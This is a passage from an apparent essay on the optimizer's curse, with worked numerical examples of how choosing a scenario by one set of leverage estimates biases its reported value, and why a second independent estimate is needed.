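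For example, suppose two equally likely scenarios each have a true leverage of 1, and each guess is equally likely to be 3 or one third. We choose the scenario with the higher A guess. At least one of the two A guesses is 3 in three cases out of four, so the chosen scenario's A guess has a geometric mean of 1.7. Its B guess is still equally likely to be 3 or one third, so its geometric mean is 1. The proof also works with arithmetic means, but only if the B guesses are unbiased on that scale. The B guesses in this example are biased on that scale, because their arithmetic mean is 1.67 and the true leverage is 1.

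The same method works for a funder who divides effort. If A sets the split at 90/10 and a second team then guesses 1.2 and 0.9, the funder should expect an average leverage of 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.17, instead of 2.73.

An unbiased estimate of the chosen scenario's leverage doesn't prevent a wrong choice. Suppose two equally likely scenarios have true leverages of 1 and 2, and two independent sets of guesses, A and B, are typically off by a factor of 3. Someone who chooses using A alone picks the lower-leverage scenario 33% of the time. Averaging A and B before choosing would lower this to 26%, but would leave no independent guess for estimating the chosen scenario's leverage.

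If one estimate is more accurate, people also have to decide whether to use it to choose a scenario or to report that scenario's value. In the same example, suppose one estimate is typically off by a factor of 2 and the other by a factor of 5. People who choose with the better estimate pick the worse scenario 24% of the time, and the value they report is typically off by a factor of 5. If they swap the estimates, the reported value is more accurate, but they pick the worse scenario 38% of the time. Someone picking a career should usually choose with the better estimate. The reverse might suit a funder whose main question is whether to spend the money at all.

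The bias comes back if people change their choice after looking at B. If a planner switches from short to medium timelines because the B estimate is higher for medium timelines, the planner has now used B to choose and would need a third estimate to value the new choice.

Published figures rarely allow this check because it needs two independent estimates. In Forethought's note, for example, a reader could pick the most valuable future from Taylor's column and take its value from MacAskill's, but the two authors share so many assumptions that MacAskill's figure may contain many of the same errors.
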